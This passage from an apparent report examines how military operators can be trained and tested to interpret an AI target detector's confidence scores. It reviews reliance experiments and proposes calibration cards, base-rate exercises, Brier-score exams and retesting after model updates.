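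Interactive tools can also seem more helpful than they are. Liu and colleagues let some participants change the details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI's help more useful but did not make better decisions. In a follow-up, they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. A course evaluation that only asks trainees whether the tool was useful would not reveal these problems.

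### Practice with an aid that makes mistakes

Instructors can let trainees see an aid fail instead of telling them that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the operators could check each diagnosis against system readings before acting on it. Some of them had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training.

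The experimenters measured how thoroughly operators verified each diagnosis by how much of the necessary information they looked at. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more. Operators in general still checked too little, and those who followed the aid's false diagnoses tended to be the ones who checked least. So the training improved a habit that protects against overreliance, but the experiment had too few people and false diagnoses to be more than much weaker evidence that it reduced wrong actions.

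He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had less success with a more elaborate version in *To Err Is AI!*. Their 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews, and the AI was right on eight in each set. Between the sets, most participants worked through eight practice reviews, in which they corrected the highlights, judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

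| Participants who did the practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice when their first answer was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to wrong advice when their first answer was right | 36% | 39% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |

Underreliance rose, overreliance did not fall, and accuracy went down. Participants would have scored 80 percent by always following the AI. The first two rows show that, even before the practice, they accepted right advice hardly more often than wrong advice. The figure for wrong advice is rough, because each person saw only two wrong answers from the AI in a set. But the comparison suggests that participants could barely tell good advice from bad, before or after the eight practice reviews.

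The practice may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the changes in all the groups, including the control group. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so tiredness could have lowered everyone's accuracy.

The choice of practice cases could also matter. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the practice as typical would have followed its advice too rarely. Acceptance of correct advice fell most, from 43 to 29 percent, among people who saw the AI's worst cases first. In the group that saw its best cases first, 14 of 60 people later scored at least 80 percent, compared with 9 of 58 in the worst-first group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and He and colleagues found no significant effect of order. Still, an instructor who fills an exercise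 with striking failures should tell the class how rare they are in normal use.

The two experiments also differ in how well people could check advice they had come to doubt. Bahner's operators could look up readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis. The people reading hotel reviews had only the review itself, a set of guidelines and some highlighted words. Seeing an aid fail is probably more useful to an operator who can then check a second sensor than to one who can only look longer at the same image.

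### Correcting people's view of their own skill

Someone who overrates their own judgement will reject good advice even if they understand the AI perfectly. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a remedy with 249 people, who answered sets of six difficult logic questions with four options each. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After the first set, half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes.

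People who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly relied on the AI less than others. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance much more accurate, but overall it did not significantly improve reliance or final accuracy. People who had overrated themselves began to rely on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse than before in both reliance and accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that this second group learned from the tutorial that they were better than they had thought, and then felt superior to the AI.

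Part of this pattern may be due to luck. With only six questions in a set, a person who guesses badly gets a low score, looks overconfident, and will probably do better on the next set even without training. A person who guesses well looks too modest and will probably do worse next time. Both changes are in the direction He and colleagues found. But their explanation is also plausible, and it matters for a class of experienced soldiers. Telling a modest and capable gunner "you are better at this than you think" could lead the gunner to dismiss a detector that is more accurate than the gunner is.

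*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied people's confidence in single answers instead of their overall skill. This is closer to what an operator needs, because each disagreement with the software calls for its own decision. In the example at the start of this section, a person who is right 65 percent of the time but always feels 90 percent sure will never switch to an AI that displays a perfectly calibrated 80 percent, and so gets 65 answers right in 100 instead of 80.

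They first tried three exercises without any AI. One asked people to think about why the opposite answer might be true, another asked them to treat their answer as a bet, and the third gave them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Thinking about the opposite answer and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but people found thinking about the opposite answer more demanding and liked it less.

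In a further study, Ma and colleagues added AI advice and compared people who had done such an exercise on their own confidence with people who had not. The exercise reduced underreliance and improved performance but did not reduce overreliance. This is the clearest improvement in final decisions from any of the training methods here. The likely reason is that people who learned they were right less often than they thought became more willing to accept a better adviser. If a detector had become worse than its operators, that willingness would do harm unless the detector's displayed scores also fell.

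### Making the figures easier to understand

If people misuse an accuracy figure because they don't understand it, a better explanation should help. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 281 people assessed loan applications with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants learned this figure, and some of those also received an analogy comparing it with something more familiar. Similar analogies have helped patients understand medical risks, for instance by comparing the protection a treatment gives with the protection a car alarm gives against theft.

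The analogies did not lead to more appropriate reliance, even among people who were poor with numbers, though they slightly improved some ratings of trust. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several fields, confirmed the result. He and colleagues conclude that people had probably understood the figure well enough, and rejected advice because they overestimated their own skill at assessing loans.

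Work by Yin and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, also shows that stating a model's accuracy may have little effect on reliance. People predicted whether someone would want to see a date again. With no stated accuracy, they switched to the model's answer in 30 percent of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 percent did not change this. Figures of 90 and 95 percent raised reliance, but people still agreed with the model in only about 80 percent of their final decisions. Once they learned halfway through how accurate the model had been on their own cases, the stated figure no longer had an effect. Relying on observed accuracy is reasonable after many cases, but an operator who has seen ten detections should give more weight to a sound test with hundreds.

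A stated figure helped in the combat identification experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, perhaps because it gave people information they could not work out from the person in front of them. A loan assessor who has an opinion about every applicant has, or thinks they have, more reason to ignore the figure.

Teaching works better for the arithmetic of base rates. Suppose 2 percent of the vehicles in an area are tanks, and a detector flags 80 percent of the tanks and 3 percent of the other vehicles. Many people who hear these percentages will guess that a flagged vehicle is a tank with a chance of about 80 percent. The answer is easier to find with counts:

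- Of 1,000 vehicles, 20 are tanks, and the detector flags 16 of them.
- Of the other 980 vehicles, it flags about 29.
- So 16 of the 45 flagged vehicles are tanks, or 36 percent.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They have to start from a single group that mixes tanks and other vehicles in the proportions an operator would meet. If an instructor instead says that the detector flags 800 of 1,000 tanks and 30 of 1,000 other vehicles, the counts no longer show that tanks are rare.

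*Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared two computer tutorials. One taught people to turn percentages into counts, and the other taught them to put the percentages into Bayes's rule, the formula that combines a base rate with new evidence. People in both groups could apply what they had learned to new kinds of problem. But those taught to use counts solved more problems immediately after the lesson and kept the skill better in tests up to about three months later, by which time many of those taught the formula had lost the skill.

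The study used written problems that supplied every number, so it can't show whether a trained operator would remember the method when a box appears on the screen, or would know the base rate to use. But it is one of the few results on how long a skill lasts. The experiments by He, Bharos and Gadiraju and by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested people minutes after the training. If the effect is weak that soon, it is unlikely to be strong after a six-month deployment.

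### Prompts and more transparent displays

Training can also take place during the work, with software that monitors how people use the advice and prompts them when they seem to trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested this in simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, where participants accepted or rejected an automated aid's advice. Each participant used two displays, one that showed little of the information behind the advice and one that showed more. The study also varied the prompts. When a participant trusted the aid too much or too little, a prompt told them to take their time and check the display carefully.

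The prompts did not help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and they did not add to the benefit of the more transparent display, which did improve these decisions. People also decided faster with that display, reported less workload, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use.

Like Li's warning, a prompt to be careful doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular piece of advice. A display can show, for example, that a recommended vehicle would run out of fuel, so the person can reject that recommendation and accept the next one. For a target classifier, a display might similarly show how old the image is, which sensor produced it and whether testers have tried the model at that angle. Nobody in the Australian study worked with a classifier's scores, though, and a vehicle's displayed route and fuel are easier to check than a network's reasons for calling a blurred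 shape a tank.

### Which errors each method reduced

Only some of the experiments allow a comparison of both kinds of error with final accuracy.

| Method | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the AI's faults (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) | No improvement | Worse, though perhaps not because of the practice | Fell from 67 to 63 percent |
| Tutorial on one's own skill (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) | No clear improvement overall | Better among people who had overrated themselves | No clear improvement overall, and worse among people who had underrated themselves |
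| Exercises in judging one's confidence (Ma and colleagues) | No improvement | Improved | Improved |
| Analogies for stated accuracy (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

None of these four methods reduced overreliance, which on a weapon display is the error that can lead to a strike on the wrong people. The evidence that training can reduce it comes from Chiang and Yin's lesson on unfamiliar data and, less directly, from the extra checking by Bahner's operators. Both studies dealt with a specific way the aid could fail, while the methods in the table dealt mostly with people's general opinion of the AI or themselves.

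The AIs in the table also performed better than the participants. A training method that looks useless or even harmful in these results could be valuable for a crew that performs better than its detector.

These experiments also differ from the operator's task in how they handled confidence scores. In the studies by He, Bharos and Gadiraju and by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, the AI gave an answer without a confidence score. Ma and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence but trained them to judge their own. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people can learn to read a score correctly, for instance by discounting a 90 percent score on an image from a new camera angle while still using it to decide which detections to check first.

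None of the training experiments described here tested military operators with a real target classifier and its scores. Most recruited civilians to judge reviews, loans or logic puzzles. Soldiers can practise for weeks instead of minutes, but those who check the AI's advice in the classroom might not do so when they are afraid and short of time. An army could test the training with recordings from its own exercises, where it knows what every vehicle was. It could train half of a group of operators, then test all of them on the same detections.

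## What to teach and test in an operator course

To run such a trial, an army would need a course about its own detector rather than a general course on AI, because a score of 90 percent can mean quite different things on different detectors. Published courses offer good templates for an exam but contain little about scores.

### What published courses contain

The most detailed public examples are draft manuals and syllabuses for the Maven Smart System, which are dated March 2026 and bear the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF). The drafts are marked "unofficial" and "not for operational use" and posted on a website outside the government's domains. It is unclear whether the command issued them or has ever taught from them.

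USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 4A* (2026) describes three days of training for intelligence staff. In the final exercise, trainees prepare a map display, alerts and a list of targets, and after 90 minutes the examiner cuts off the reports from an area called Tiger. A trainee who then briefs Tiger as "clear" fails the whole exam, because the correct answer is "unknown". The examiner also asks how the trainee knows a target is confirmed, and the trainee must point to a source. USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus — SL 4B* (2026), for artillery staff, has a similar exercise in which reports on the effects of strikes stop arriving. Neither syllabus mentions a classifier's confidence score.

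USAREUR-AF's *TM-40M — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), a manual for engineers who build models on Maven, requires every automated recommendation to include a confidence score and the data behind it. But the only measures it requires in a model's test report are accuracy, precision, recall (the share of real targets that the model finds) and F1, which combines precision and recall. None of them tests calibration, so a developer could meet that minimum and still give operators a score that nobody has compared with how often the model is right.

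The manual's examples are mostly forecasts, such as whether units will be ready. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages the development of Maven's image models, has its own training. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* reported in 2024 that developers and users take separate courses. Both courses end with a three-round scenario about a troubled model, with a new twist in each round. NGA also asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Unlike the pledge, the scenario could test whether someone recognises a failing model.

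Other published advice is more general. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, want commanders and operators to have training and experience in how to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs. Eichler and Thompson, in *War on the Rocks*, call for training in probability. None of this advice specifies what an operator should learn about a particular score, so course designers have to infer most of the lessons from research on scores and from arithmetic.

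### A card for each model version

A course should first teach operators what the confidence number on their screen is. Maven alone uses "confidence" in several senses. In USAREUR-AF's *TM-40A — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), the draft manual for intelligence staff, analysts rate their confidence in a target's location as high, medium or low. They also rate each important assessment and give a short reason. Those ratings are human judgements, whereas a percentage beside a detection box might be a softmax score, a share of votes or a similarity score. Operators don't need the formula, but they do need one plain sentence about what the number is and which version of the model produces it.

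The sentence could go at the top of a printed card, above a table of how often the model was right at each score. This invented extract covers detections scored between 85 and 95 percent and counts each vehicle once. The last column allows for chance.

| Sensor, range and weather | Label | Right, of those checked | Share right | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera, under 2 km, clear | Tank | 276 of 300 | 92% | 88–95% |
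| Thermal camera, under 2 km, clear | Tank | 164 of 200 | 82% | 76–87% |
| Thermal camera, under 2 km, clear | Truck | 66 of 100 | 66% | 56–75% |
| Thermal camera, 2–4 km, rain | Truck | 7 of 12 | 58% | 28–85% |
| Any sensor, snow | Any | None checked | Unknown | Unknown |

All of these detections would show about 90 percent on the screen. An operator with the card would expect one thermal "truck" in three to be wrong, and would see that the figure for rain is little better than a guess. The card also has to give the share of test objects that were targets, because the rates change when targets become rarer.

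Most rows of a real card would be blank. Four sensors, three ranges, four kinds of weather and ten labels make 480 combinations, so checking 100 detections in each would require 48,000 detections for this one band of scores. Filling the gaps with an average would be a mistake, because an average can hide a much lower rate for some groups, as a prediction set's overall rate can for trucks. Calibrating each group separately helps, but the computer scientist Aaron Roth pointed out at an Army workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), that groups overlap. For example, a truck in a thermal image at 3 km in the rain belongs to four groups.

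The card should therefore list untested conditions, such as snow, a camera pointing straight down, or tanks without turrets. It should also list questions that operators cannot answer from any score, even in the best-tested row.

| Question about a "truck" scored 95% | Where an answer might come from |
|---|---|
| Could it be something that isn't on the label list? | A closer look by someone who considers other objects |
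| Whose truck is it? | Positions of friendly units, markings, where it came from |
| Are the people in it lawful targets, and what do they intend? | Other intelligence, their behaviour, a legal adviser |
| Are there civilians nearby? | A wider view and a longer watch |
| Is the record of the building beside it still correct? | The date of the entry and a recent image |

A critic might reply that operators should not see a score at all when so much about it is unknown. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli argues that no training can reliably prepare a person for a number whose meaning shifts with context. Oktenli wants systems to show whether the present case falls within the conditions they were validated for, and to leave more of the decision to people when it doesn't.

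That is mostly right. In snow, the percent sign on "90%" adds nothing and may mislead, so the display could read "not tested in snow" and use the score only to sort the queue. But a box without a number may look more certain than one marked 60 percent, and Li and colleagues did not test whether hiding bad scores helps. Software can also only warn about changes it was built to recognise. It can check the camera and the season, but it may not detect that the enemy has begun covering its tanks with logs. Operators would still need training with the display Oktenli wants, though less of that training would be about the number.

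### Repeated detections and second models

Suppose a detector scores a vehicle at 0.9 in ten successive frames. If the score is calibrated on a test in which half the objects were targets, and if the frames were independent, each frame would multiply the odds that the vehicle is a target by nine. Ten frames would give odds of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. That figure is far too high because the frames are not independent. They show the same object to the same model, from almost the same angle and in the same light, so whatever caused a mistake in the first frame is probably still there in the tenth.

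A more realistic calculation starts with 1,000 objects that the detector labels "tank" at 0.9, of which 900 are tanks. Of the 100 mistakes, 40 come from momentary glare and disappear in later frames. The other 60 are decoys and farm machines that look like tanks from this angle, and they keep the label. If all the real tanks keep it too, 960 objects still have the label after ten frames, and 94 percent of them are tanks, up from 90 percent after the first frame.

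Two models trained on the same images share many of their mistakes, which makes their agreement less reliable. Suppose each decides between "tank" and "no tank" and is right about 90 objects in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one object, and they would be right 99 percent of the time when they agreed. If instead both are wrong about seven, they agree on 94 objects and are right about 87 of those, or 93 percent.

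Test results have the same problem, which is why the card counts vehicles instead of frames. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a test is worth with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ how strongly the results for one vehicle's frames resemble each other, from 0 to 1. A test with 1,000 frames of ten vehicles and a ρ of 0.8 is worth about 12 separate sightings.

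The draft intelligence manual from USAREUR-AF already has a rule against double counting. If a product seems to rest on several sources but they all trace back to one report, staff must correct the product before distributing it. The rule is about intelligence reports, and extending it to models and video frames is an inference, but the reasoning is the same.

Trainees can apply this in an exercise. The instructor shows them a thermal image of a long vehicle under trees, labelled "missile launcher". According to the card, two in three such detections are right. Trainees may choose one further check: more video from the same camera, another model trained on the same thermal images, a colleague watching the same feed, or a radar pass from the other side.

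The radar is usually the best choice. Suppose it reports a launcher for 80 percent of launchers and 10 percent of trucks. If the chance that the object is a launcher starts at 67 percent, a positive result raises it to 94 percent and a negative result lowers it to 31 percent. A check is worth the time when its result could change the decision. But if the main worry is that the launcher is friendly, the radar can't help, and the trainee should call the unit whose vehicles might be there.

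A study that Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech presented at the National Academies workshop supports teaching operators to look beyond the software's answer. Participants who better understood the situation behind the software's suggestions trusted its abilities less and were better at recognising its mistakes.

### Exercises with the card

To practise with a new base rate, trainees might get a score of 80 percent that was calibrated on a test in which half the vehicles were targets, and be told that intelligence staff now expect only one vehicle in 20 to be a target. The trainees should arrive at 17 percent, either with the odds correction or by counting vehicles. In another version, the camera angle has also changed, and trainees should answer that they cannot convert the score until someone tests the detector at that angle.

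Trainees practise spotting untested conditions by comparing short video clips with the card. Some clips should show an obvious difference, such as snow, and others a subtler one, such as a steeper camera angle. In one clip, the only clue should be a software version number that differs from the one on the card. Some clips should look unusual but show well-tested conditions, so that nobody can pass by answering "untested" every time. One clip should show a snowy wood with no detection boxes, and, as with Tiger, a trainee who reports the wood as clear fails.

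In a third exercise, operators work out what 20 checked detections can show about a supplier's figure of 90 percent. The 20 should each be of a different vehicle and be drawn at random from detections scored at about 90.

| Number right, out of 20 | Chance of that many or fewer if the true rate is 90% | The same chance if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 32% | 96% |
| 16 | 13% | 89% |
| 15 | 4% | 76% |
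| 14 | 1% | 58% |

If 14 or fewer are right, the unit has good reason to doubt the 90 percent. Trainees tend to misread such a table in two ways, and the instructor should raise both. They take the 1 percent as the chance that the supplier is right, when it is how often a detector that is right 90 percent of the time would get 14 or fewer right out of 20. They also take a good result as strong evidence for the supplier's figure, but 20 detections are too few to rule out a much worse detector.

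A unit that repeats the check every week will also get false alarms about the detector. Over a year, a detector that is right 90 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of at least one week with 14 or fewer correct detections. After a bad week, the sensible response is to draw a larger sample and check every detection until that sample's result is in.

Operators should not be calculating odds under fire, so the staff can do the arithmetic before the mission and turn it into a few rules, such as "forward tanks above 90 in clear weather" and "in snow, get a second sensor first". Operators then need to recognise which rule applies, and they can practise this until it takes seconds.

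Many targeting decisions are also less urgent than the objection suggests. The soldier in the trail scenario had about ten minutes, and the Israeli officers who described 20-second checks were working through a long list of names. No course can fix a pace of work that leaves no time for a necessary check, so a commander has to slow the queue or add people.

### Scoring the trainees

A written test on definitions would not show whether trainees can use a score. The exam should give them detections with known answers, together with the card, and ask how likely each label is to be right. The examiner can grade those numbers with the Brier score, the same average squared gap that *ConfidenceBench* used for language models:

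Brier score = average of (stated chance − outcome)²

The outcome is again 1 or 0, and lower is better. Suppose 60 percent of the labels in the exam are right.

| What the trainee does | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.33 |
| Always says 60% | 0.24 |
| Says 90% for half the cases and 30% for the rest, and both figures prove accurate | 0.15 |

Trainees get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate. If a label has a chance p of being right and the trainee says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p × (1 − p), where lower is better. The trainee controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Exaggerating to look decisive or hedging to look careful makes the expected score worse.

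If 60 percent of detections are correct, a trainee who always says 60 percent is calibrated but can't tell good detections from bad. That trainee's expected Brier score is 0.24, and lower is better, so the pass mark has to be below 0.24. This baseline is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of detections that are correct, so it changes with the cases, and examiners should compare scores only between people who judged the same ones. In a short exam, the worse trainee can also score better by chance. A trainee who always says 90 percent would beat one who always says 60 percent about 5 percent of the time with 20 cases, and less than 2 percent of the time with 40.

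An exam built from exercise recordings should only ask questions whose answers someone can establish, such as whether a vehicle was a tank or a truck. It should leave out whether people were hostile. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) notes that operators can in principle verify whether a machine identified a vehicle correctly, but that an assessment of enemy intent may remain in dispute even after the event.

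Trainees who estimate well can still make bad decisions, so the exam should also record their decisions. It could include 80 detections, 60 right and 20 wrong, and have trainees forward or reject each one. At half a minute each, that takes 40 minutes.

| Trainee's habit | Right detections rejected (underreliance) | Wrong detections forwarded (overreliance) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards everything | 0 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 75% |
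| Rejects a quarter at random | 15 of 60 | 15 of 20 | 63% |
| Rejects mainly in untested conditions | 6 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 85% |
| Rejects nearly everything | 54 of 60 | 1 of 20 | 31% |

If trainees were graded only on overall accuracy, one who forwarded everything would rank second, despite sending every false target to the next stage. Setting separate pass marks for forwarding false targets and rejecting real ones prevents this. A commander should set each mark according to how bad that error would be.

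One trainee's results give only a rough estimate. A trainee who forwards 6 of 20 wrong detections has forwarded 30 percent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. With 100 wrong detections shown over several sessions and the same 30 percent forwarded, the range would narrow to about 21 to 40 percent.

An exam needs many wrong detections to measure overreliance, so the instructor should tell trainees afterwards how rare such errors are in normal use, as after any exercise with many failures. Having to state a probability may make trainees more careful than they would be at work, so part of the exam should leave out these estimates and run at the speed of a real shift.

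### Retesting after a change

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend treating operators of AI like aircrew, who train throughout the year and are constantly evaluated. They use the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing moved the engines on an existing airliner, which changed how it flew, and added software to make it handle like the older model. That let the company sell it as an update, without the pilot training a new aircraft would have required. On two flights, faulty sensor readings made the software push the nose down, and the crews lost control and everyone aboard died.

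Christianson and colleagues point out that the software wasn't AI. A new detector version can still create the same problem, because the screen looks the same and the operators' habits come from the old version. Changing the softmax temperature alone can turn a score of 84 percent into 63 or 98 percent. Even a more accurate model can make a crew's decisions worse if the crew keeps using the old threshold.

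A new version should therefore come with a new card and a short retest. The examiner could run the same recordings through both versions and test trainees on the detections whose scores changed most, to see whether they are still following the old rules. If the sensor changes, operators need recordings from the new one. Moving to another theatre changes the landscape, the vehicles and the base rate, so operators need local recordings and should treat scores as untested until some exist.

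The draft engineers' manual from USAREUR-AF lists retraining and drift detection (watching for changes in the data or in a model's results) as engineers' duties. But it allows up to 30 days after deployment for a monitoring plan, and an operator could make thousands of decisions in that time. Whoever approves an update should have the card and the retest ready the day it goes live.

Crews should also retest on a schedule, even when nothing has changed. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. An operator whose detector is right 98 percent of the time sees about one error in every 50 detections, which is too little practice at recognising errors.

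### What commanders, lawyers and test teams need

A course can end up shifting blame onto operators. USAREUR-AF's *TM-10 — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), the draft manual for ordinary users, comes close to this in a warning about text from language models. If a user briefs a commander on unverified AI output that turns out to be wrong, the manual says, "that is on you — not the AI".

The rule is fair when the user can check. In one of the manual's examples, a sergeant opens the 14 personnel records behind an alert and finds that two of them look like data-entry errors. An operator who has only a blurred shape and a score has no such records to open. The drafts don't hold the user responsible for everything, since the engineers' manual makes engineers responsible for a model that gets worse without obvious signs.

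Untrained operators would face the same screen, and the same questions after a bad strike, so withholding training would not protect them. Assigning each duty to whoever has the information to carry it out would protect them better. Developers and test teams should answer for the card, commanders for the threshold and the time allowed for checks, and operators for using the card properly. For each decision, the system should record the score, the model version, the conditions and the time available. If an operator followed a card that was wrong, the investigation should start with the people who wrote it.

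*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), written for NATO's military leaders though not NATO policy, recommends that commanders know enough to question suppliers. It also warns that AI can fail unpredictably outside the conditions of its training data. For a target classifier, a commander should know how many of every 100 forwarded detections are likely to be wrong at each threshold in current conditions, but doesn't need to calculate a Brier score. Commanders should also consider how long checking takes. If each check takes five minutes, a staff with eight hours a day for checking can check 96 detections. If 200 arrive that day, the commander has to decide whether the other 104 wait or go forward unchecked.

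Lawyers need to know what counted as "right" in the test. A rate of 92 percent for "tank" is evidence about the type of vehicle, not 92 percent certainty that the target is lawful. Lawyers also need the test's date and conditions, and a list of the further checks that were available, because the duty to verify a target depends on what was feasible at the time.

Test teams have the most work to do, since every lesson depends on their figures. They should add calibration to the standard test report, break it down by condition, and state the number of separate vehicles in each row. At the National Academies workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology contrasted AI with radar, which has 80 years of testing and operator experience. Frase recommended that the Army store data on how its AI performs after deployment and share it between programmes.

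For a detector, those data should include random samples of the detections operators rejected and of the images in which the software drew no box. Otherwise the card will be based mostly on detections someone chose to follow up, and neither the test team nor the operators will know how many targets they are missing.
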